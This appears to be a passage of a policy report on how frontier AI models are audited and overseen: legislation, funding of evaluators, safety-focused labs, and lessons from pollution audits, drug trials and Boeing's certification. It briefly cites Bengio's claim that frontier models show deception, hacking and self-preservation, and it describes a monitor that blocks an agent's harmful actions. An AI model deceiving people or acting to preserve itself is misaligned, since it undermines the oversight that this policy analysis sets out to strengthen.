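John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported. Legislators tightened the wording, and the final law requires expertise in AI safety. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This criticism is fair as long as AI auditors lack agreed standards like those in accounting, although the yearly audits might help to create them.

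The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the audit rule covers, a first fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's 3% fine would be $15 million, and the gap grows for larger companies. A big lab could easily pay the Illinois fine to keep an auditor out, but it would have to explain why to customers and the press.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released the draft text on 2 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The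 proposal also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Testing before internal use would cover research models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which a law that covers only releases might miss. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to everyone alive, criticized an earlier Senate bill on these grounds. It argued that without a duty to disclose, the government cannot know what companies have built until they release it.

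Finding evaluators to put inside companies would probably be harder than paying for them. Ten at each of the six companies in the White House accord would make 60 people. At the $464,000 per person that AVERI budgeted, including other costs, they would cost about $28 million a year, less than a third of what the Great American AI Act would give CAISI. But if 300 people now do this work full-time, the government would need a fifth of them.

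The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considered the same choice when commenting on another plan, which relied on private assessors. It argued that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also warned that mandatory testing is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. An overworked agency would have to delay safe models or approve others after a hurried review.

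Government evaluators are not automatically impartial either. An administration could go easy on a company that supplies its armed forces, or delay a model from a company that has criticized the president. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may also come to see its problems as the company does, as critics have often said of bank examiners who work on site. Publishing the evaluators' reports, at least in part, would make either kind of bias harder to hide.

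The draft bill's delay may matter even more. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four months, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate, it would grow about 23-fold before the evaluators started work.

Other proposals leave the testing to private organizations. The MONITOR Act in the Senate and the FRONTIER Act in the House would both rely on independent verification organizations. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't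 depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The draft would still give evaluators a useful duty that many lack now, which is to report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, whatever their client wanted.

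California has so far made outside checks optional. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the state will approve verification organizations, and a lab that uses one can cite the audit if someone later sues it. The audit would be relevant to the lab's liability but would not settle it. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop recommendations on mandatory verification and auditors based inside companies.

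The strongest bill may not pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that the modest ones that became law mostly reflected what companies already did. The Hugging Face attack happened after that comparison ended and may have changed what legislators are willing to support. Federal law could also weaken existing requirements. The version of the Great American AI Act described in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* would require audits twice a year, but for three years it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on AI development, probably including the Illinois audit rule.

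### The Health Effects Institute

A checker might depend less on either government or industry if the two shared its cost. The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has studied air pollution since 1980, with the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of vehicles and engines typically each paying about half of its core budget. Before it existed, regulators and manufacturers distrusted each other's research. Manufacturers also had a reason to want credible studies, because the Clean Air Act required them to show that new emission controls did not create unreasonable risks.

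The institute has its own board, whose first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee of scientists plans the research, invites proposals and chooses who will do each study. A second committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, reviews the finished work and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with it. The institute publishes negative results as well as positive ones. It makes no policy recommendations, so a car maker can accept its findings about soot and still oppose a new limit.

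The Health Effects Institute's best-known test came after the EPA set limits on fine particles in 1997. The agency had relied partly on two large studies, one by Harvard researchers in six American cities and another using American Cancer Society data. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the society instead opened their data to a new team that the institute chose, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

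The Harvard study had found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Krewski's team put the figure at 28%. The team also tried many other ways of analysing the data and reported in 2000 that the main findings of both studies held up. This strengthened the case for regulating the car makers, who had helped to pay for the work.

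The institute also published corrections that made particle pollution look less dangerous, although the EPA was one of its sponsors. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whose study of 90 cities the institute had funded, found that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of particles on daily deaths. The estimated increase in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre fell from 0.41% to 0.21%. Two famous cases can't rule out subtler bias, such as a reluctance to fund certain questions, but they would be surprising if either sponsor controlled the results.

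An institute of this kind for AI would be affordable. If it had the British institute's budget of £66 million, governments would pay £33 million and six companies could pay £5.5 million each, about what OpenAI has given to the Alignment Project. A law could make the companies' contributions compulsory, so that it would be harder for a company to punish the institute for a report. The law could also guarantee the government's half for several years, because a minister might dislike a finding as much as a company does.

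Shared funding would not give an AI institute access to unreleased models. A pollution researcher can buy a car or measure the air beside a road without asking anyone, but only the lab can provide an unreleased model. The institute would therefore need a legal right to examine models as well as a secure income. It might also need to work faster, since Krewski's team took about three years and a lab can train and replace several models in that time. Joint research of this kind seems better suited to slower disputes, such as whether a test for deception works, than to deciding whether a lab may release a model next month.

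## The case for founding a separate safety-focused lab

A company that trains its own frontier model can examine it without another company's consent or a law granting access. Its researchers can search the training data, repeat part of the training with one thing changed, and study the finished model for as long as they like. Its leaders can also decide never to release it. Some safety researchers have therefore concluded that they should leave the labs that frustrate them and build their own models.

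Owning a model gives the new lab access only to its own work. What it learns will make other companies' models safer only if those models go wrong in similar ways and the other companies pay attention.

### Three departures

Dario Amodei, a leading figure behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. In an interview reported by Business Today (2026), Amodei asked why anyone would keep arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He thought it better for each side to pursue its own vision. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused companies among those building it.

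A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima attributes the founders' departure from OpenAI to personal grievances and disputes over power and credit, as well as safety. According to The Decoder, Amodei and Greg Brockman disagreed about whether OpenAI might one day sell artificial general intelligence to governments, an idea Amodei found completely unacceptable. Amodei also tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models, and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. The safety argument could be right even if the founders had other motives, but people who wanted more control are poorly placed to judge whether the world is safer with them in charge.

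Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he resigned from OpenAI. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product", a safe AI system much smarter than people. The founders reasoned that a lab with nothing else to sell wouldn't be distracted by product cycles and could protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. They also plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but they don't explain how anyone would measure that.

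Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that frontier models were showing signs of deception, hacking and self-preservation, and that he wanted to put safety before commercial imperatives. The Decoder reported that he made LawZero a nonprofit because he doubted that commercial labs would stay true to their missions.

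Bengio also wants to build a different kind of AI from the large labs, which increasingly build agents that pursue goals. LawZero's "Scientist AI" would instead learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully. Such a system could guard another developer's agent by estimating the probability that the agent's next action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By January 2026, this research had made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin", he told Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*.

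In October 2026, Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero, which he wrote lacked "time, and people like you".

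### Money, revenue and the frontier

| | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | For-profit company | Nonprofit |
| Main sources of money | Investors and customers | Investors | Governments and donors |
| Need for revenue | Immediate | Postponed | None, but it needs further grants |
| Trains frontier models | Yes | Unknown | Not so far |

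Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and Google, so it has to keep paying for larger models and selling access to them. Its reputation for safety has helped it win business customers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Customers have good reason to pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private, but much less reason to pay for research into disasters that would mostly harm other people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei has admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

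SSI has avoided that pressure for longer. By July 2026, it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It has just over 50 employees, so it has raised up to $140 million per employee. Investors who pay this much expect a return eventually, and by August some were already pressing for progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One investor said a first model was days away, but no launch appears to have followed.

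Outsiders can't tell how close SSI is to the frontier. In July the chipmaker Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to supply systems that would increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026), which suggests that its largest experiments were still to come.

LawZero began with about $30 million, which Bengio expected to last 18 months. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) in September 2026. That would last about ten years at the original rate of spending, but it is only about a thirty-fifth of what SSI has raised. Anthropic expects to spend about that much each year on its evaluation partnership with Accenture alone. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

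At its launch, LawZero (2025) said that being a nonprofit would insulate it from market and government pressure. It now depends heavily on two governments. Depending on two is safer than depending on one, but either might want something in return, such as local jobs or a national AI industry. The Logic reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has already said the country needs its own infrastructure for safety research.

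Every new lab also needs chips. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia on the same day that Nvidia announced its investment in SSI. Google, a direct competitor of the large labs, has also supplied SSI with chips, according to The Decoder. A founder may be able to study a model without anyone's permission, but training one usually requires help from companies that profit from faster AI development.

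### How a new lab might influence the others

A safety-focused lab can show that a company can take a precaution and still compete. An executive can more easily dismiss a charity's proposal as impractical than a practice that a successful competitor already follows. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, becoming the first large lab with rules that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

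The spread of safety policies is the best evidence that other labs copy Anthropic, but Anthropic wasn't the only cause. METR had developed the underlying idea, and the British government asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar rules anyway, though perhaps later or with weaker promises. Imitation could also weaken safety rules, since a lab that relaxes its own gives its competitors an excuse to do the same.

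Other labs have also taken up Anthropic's research. In October 2023, Anthropic used a method called sparse autoencoders to separate a small language model's internal activity into features that people could interpret. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. But researchers outside the large labs published similar work at almost the same time, so the idea could have spread without Anthropic.

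Amodei also told Fortune (2023) that training a model on an explicit set of principles made it more transparent and easier to control. OpenAI later took a similar approach by training its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules, although it may have reached the idea independently.

In a more recent case involving outside evaluators, Apollo Research described its pilot at OpenAI two months after Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but by then the White House accord had given both labs a reason to bring in outsiders.

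A new lab can also hire people who would otherwise have to choose between an employer they distrust and losing access to frontier models. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI. Safety staff can more easily threaten to resign when they have somewhere else to work, so their managers may listen more carefully. If they do resign, though, the old lab loses some of the people most likely to object.

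That loss could be large if many people took Bengio's advice. In August 2026, 1,376 engineers and other experts at leading labs, including Anthropic, signed an open letter asking for slower development until people could be sure of controlling the models. At least a quarter of them signed anonymously (Deseret News, 2026). If most of the signatories left, LawZero and others like it would gain many capable staff, but the labs would keep their models.

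Safety-focused labs also sometimes lose people to competitors. Dylan Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Gross left SSI in 2025 to join Meta's superintelligence unit.

Policymakers also listen to leaders of frontier labs because they can describe dangers they have seen in their own unreleased models. Amodei and Sam Altman both addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, and Bengio wrote that their speeches were very similar to his own. Bengio had no frontier model, so running a frontier lab is not the only way to be heard. But his scientific reputation is unusual, and few people could get the same invitation without a company's backing.

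People may also be suspicious of a company that warns about its own product. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, asked what the labs had to gain. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the labs' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but someone who sincerely fears AI may still prefer regulations that suit their own company. Anthropic's draft bill drew this suspicion.

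So far the labs' warnings have not persuaded the US government to slow development. The Trump administration has argued that America can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### One more competitor

The main objection to founding a safety-focused lab is that it adds another company to the race. A lab that delays a model for more tests risks losing customers, staff and investors to a competitor that releases first, and each strong new competitor increases that risk. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". He included Anthropic, and said it was partly luck that the company had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

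Even if a new lab doesn't speed up the others, it creates dangers of its own. Suppose five labs each produce 100 dangers a year and avert 18 of them, the rate for the embedded team in the worked example. Then 410 dangers get through each year. A sixth lab has more sympathetic leaders, who act on 80% of their safety team's reports instead of 40%, so it averts 36 of its 100 dangers but still adds 64 to the total. To offset these, it would have to persuade each of the other five labs to avert about 31 dangers instead of 18.

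The example leaves out a new lab's effect on existing labs. A new lab takes some of their staff, customers and money, which may slow them down. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, they might have helped it advance faster. But a new lab can also attract investors who would not have backed an existing one.

Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. Defenders of Anthropic can argue that the race started without its help. Critics can answer that Anthropic has since joined in fully, even running a Super Bowl advertising campaign aimed at OpenAI. Nobody can observe what the other labs would have done without Anthropic, and their release dates alone can't show whether it sped them up, because cheaper computing and better methods also shorten development.

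Any founder can also make the argument for entering the race. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Sutskever then left OpenAI to start a third company. Bengio observes that each American lab claims to be the only one that would deploy advanced AI morally, and he rejects the claim. At most one of them can be right, so founders should be wary of how convincing the argument sounds in their own case.

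LawZero seems to add the least competitive pressure, because it sells no rival product and has not trained a frontier model. For the same reason, the large labs can easily ignore it. Critics doubt that it can keep up with the frontier and worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Anthropic has more influence largely because other labs fear losing to it, so its influence is hard to separate from its contribution to the race.

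Unlike LawZero, a frontier lab can offer to slow down if others do. Anthropic's leaders have called for such coordination. But Benton warned that companies that agree to restrain themselves could face antitrust liability, and a lab that slowed down alone would lose its lead to the others.

### Safety staff inside the new lab

The founders of a safety-focused lab still have to decide where its safety staff should work, whom they report to and whether they can stop a release. Benton managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). Such teams look for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, much as Superalignment did at OpenAI. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of the systems they were building. Jacob Coxon, who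 left Anthropic a few weeks before Bengio's letter, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people did their own work as safely as possible and accepted the race.

Sympathetic leaders help only when they feel free to act. In the example above, the new lab averted 36% of its dangers because its leaders acted on 80% of reports. If competition made them ignore every warning in half of all cases, the lab would avert only 18%, the same share as the other labs. A shared mission may also make staff less willing to challenge decisions, because they trust the founders more than they would an ordinary employer.

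Anthropic has tried most of the available arrangements at the same time, from internal safety teams to outside evaluators. SSI has fully integrated safety into its work, treating safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve "in tandem". It has about 50 employees, so it may have little choice. Outsiders know almost nothing about who could object if its research went wrong, and even its investors have had limited insight into that research.

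LawZero has a board and an advisory council, whose first member was the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, to keep it aligned with its mission. Their job may soon get harder, because Bengio now believes he can turn Scientist AI into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Someone will have to check this claim, and LawZero's researchers will have the same reasons as those at any other lab to believe their own design works.

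## Whether paying or employing the checkers changes what they report

In nearly every arrangement described so far, the people who check AI models depend on a lab for money, a job or an invitation to come back. People who study auditing disagree about how much this matters.

One side holds that dependence biases even honest people. The decision researchers Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In one experiment they described, 139 professional auditors judged the same sets of accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. Nobody rewarded them for a favourable answer, so greed can't explain the difference.

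Professional norms and reputation don't always keep auditors honest. The other side argues that they are enough, because few clients would hire an auditor known for dishonesty, so an auditor should never risk its reputation for one client. The standard counterexample is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved misleading accounts for the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, but the partner in charge of the account needed it badly. A consulting firm as large as Accenture could also afford to lose Anthropic's business, but this will protect its evaluators' honesty only if the people writing the reports don't depend on keeping that one client.

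Checkers can depend on a lab in four ways. The lab may pay them, employ and manage them, have them work in its offices every day, or be somewhere they hope to work later. The last applies to almost everyone in the field, but the others vary.

| Checkers | Does the lab pay them? | Does the lab employ them? | Do they work inside the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety teams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
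| Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI | Normally | No | Yes, for four months |
| Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic | Not settled | No | Yes |
| METR | No, apart from free credits | No | Sometimes |
| Auditors under the Illinois law | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on pay comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant chooses and pays. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants and auditors both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200.

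In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

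error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the errors. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat readings, or back-checks, also showed how badly the old system worked. Auditors under the old rules reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the back-checks put 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, but the back-checks found only 19% there. About 29% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit.

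The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for soot and dust when only 14% belonged there. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

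Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the plant expected a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of the actions it took over readings above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those over readings up to one and a half times the limit.

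The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much central payment achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe a centrally paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

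### Copying the experiment for AI evaluators

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A law could make every lab pay into a fund that hires evaluators at a fixed price, much as American car makers help fund the Health Effects Institute. The price would have to cover a proper evaluation, because underpaid evaluators would be tempted to reuse the lab's own results.

Random assignment is harder because AI has perhaps five frontier labs and not many more organizations able to evaluate them, whereas Gujarat had several dozen audit firms for a few hundred plants. Some evaluators would be unsuitable for a particular lab because they have sold it monitoring tools or recently hired its staff. Evaluators also need time to learn how a lab works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in fields where this learning takes a long time. Even choosing randomly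 among three qualified evaluators every three years would stop a lab from dismissing one that had embarrassed it. The Illinois law lets labs choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's old rules let plants choose their auditors.

Back-checks might work better for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions change daily, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings. But a lab can save an exact copy of a model, so a second team can run the same tests on it weeks later. Government institutes such as the British AI Security Institute would be well suited to back-checking because they don't compete for the labs' business. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were in a similar position because they never audited the plants in the study.

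The right number of back-checks depends on how often an evaluator works. Suppose each audit visit has a 20% chance of a back-check. An auditor who files false readings on ten visits gets caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An AI evaluator who completes two assessments a year and slants both gets caught with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every assessment would therefore be better than repeating every test in a fifth of the assessments.

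The bonus for accuracy suits measurements much better than opinions. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks, a second team gets 18%, and repeated runs typically vary by 3 percentage points. The error is (12 − 18) ÷ 3 = −2, large enough to need an explanation. No similar formula can score a judgement that a lab's safeguards are adequate. Paying evaluators to agree on that judgement would discourage anyone who noticed something new from reporting it.

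Even perfect reports might not make AI models safer, because no federal regulator in the United States yet has power over them comparable to the Gujarat regulator's power over industrial plants. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had ordered the power or other utilities cut off at about a tenth of the plants, so the plants had reason to care what auditors wrote.

### Drug companies and their trials

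Medicine has evidence from many more cases, though almost none of it comes from experiments on funding. Drug companies pay for a large share of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

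Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a product reported that it worked, the first ratio would imply that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The sponsored studies did not look worse by the usual standards of method, and they were better at hiding from patients and doctors which treatment each patient had received. But their conclusions matched their results less often. That pattern would be worrying in AI too, because many people read only the conclusions of a safety report, and METR has admitted that its relationship with labs affected its drafting.

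The review is much less informative about harms, which are the main subject of AI safety evaluations. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results on harms. The pooled ratio was 1.37, but the data were compatible with ratios from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make reassuring findings rarer or almost three times as common.

These comparisons also can't show that money changed the findings, because companies may pay for trials they expect to succeed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The same problem applies here, since companies might share the cost of trials for less promising drugs.

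In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) avoided much of this difficulty by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial.

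Most of this gap arose because trials were more likely to be published if they favoured the sponsor's drug. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses or patients to suit their drugs, although they may have made choices she couldn't observe. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes them harder to hide later.

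A lab could produce a similar bias without corrupting any evaluator, by controlling which results are published. Suppose six honest teams measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task and get 14%, 16%, 19%, 21%, 24% and 26%. The average is 20%. If the lab allows only the three lowest results to be published, readers will see honest results that average about 16%.

Registering tests in advance could therefore protect readers more than a ban on lab money would. An evaluator could deposit its list of tests with a government institute before starting and later account for each one. The list would have to stay confidential at first, or the lab could train the model for the tests. If a lab cancelled an evaluation halfway through, the institute would still know about the evaluation.

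### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult new mathematics problems. Epoch had not published the problems, so that companies could not train their models on them. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%, and Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

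Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role until a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to it in January 2025. The nonprofit Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

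Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized on LessWrong, writing that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Several commenters replied that OpenAI could still gain an advantage over its competitors by repeatedly testing small experimental models on the problems to learn which methods worked best, which its competitors could not do. Some contributors might have refused to help if they had known this.

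There is no good evidence that OpenAI's funding changed a score. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result from December. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) presented Epoch's result as a reason to scrutinize AI benchmarks closely. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had used a more powerful version of the model and the two tests used partly different problems. It does show that Epoch was willing to publish a figure that embarrassed its sponsor, which its contract allowed.

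OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath would therefore have caused much less trouble if Epoch had owned the problems and named OpenAI as the funder from the start. The contract is also an imperfect example for safety work, because OpenAI wanted a difficult test that would show its progress, while a lab that commissions a test for dangerous abilities has more reason to want one it can easily pass.

Epoch has said it approached several potential funders before OpenAI. One LessWrong commenter guessed the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than 11 times the top of that range. With similar funding in 2024, Epoch could have refused a contract that required it to keep its sponsor's name secret.

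### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Employment gives a company more control over checkers than a contract does, because a manager can affect an employee's pay, promotion and daily work. The best-known case is in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees, known as authorized representatives, approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages the representatives who check its aircraft.

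Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a system called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Democratic majority of a House committee investigated for 18 months and blamed both Boeing and the FAA, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

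The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) listed "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorized representatives as one of its five main concerns. Business Jet Traveler reported that the investigators documented several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of the employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

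Other inquiries disagreed about delegation itself. In October 2019, a team of aviation authorities from several countries reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. Three months later, an expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary recommended keeping the system, with improvements. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, also denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could be improved, according to Good Morning America.

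The American aircraft industry had relied on delegation for decades before the MAX, while flying became much safer, so a single disaster can't show that delegation usually fails. Boeing also withheld information from the FAA that independent inspectors might not have discovered either.

The system had changed before the MAX, however. Boeing had long paid the engineers who checked its designs for the FAA, but the FAA used to appoint them individually, and they reported directly to FAA specialists. In 2009, Boeing adopted a system under which it selected and managed them itself. Boeing paid them under both systems, so critics who blame the change are objecting to its control over their work. Congress seems to have agreed that control was the problem. In December 2020, it let manufacturers keep paying the people who do these checks but required the FAA to approve each one and banned managers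 from interfering with their work.

A lab's safety staff have less protection than Boeing's representatives did. The representatives could tell a worried manager that the law required them to apply the FAA's standards. An OpenAI employee who assesses a model usually applies OpenAI's own standards, and no regulator approved their appointment. A law could give a few employees at each lab a similar public duty and let them call an assigned government specialist without asking permission.

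Different reporting lines may help even if the employer stays the same. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency in which an internal team that monitored ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. This study and the evidence on bank risk managers support putting safety staff in a separate division, though the two teams at the agency may have differed in other ways.

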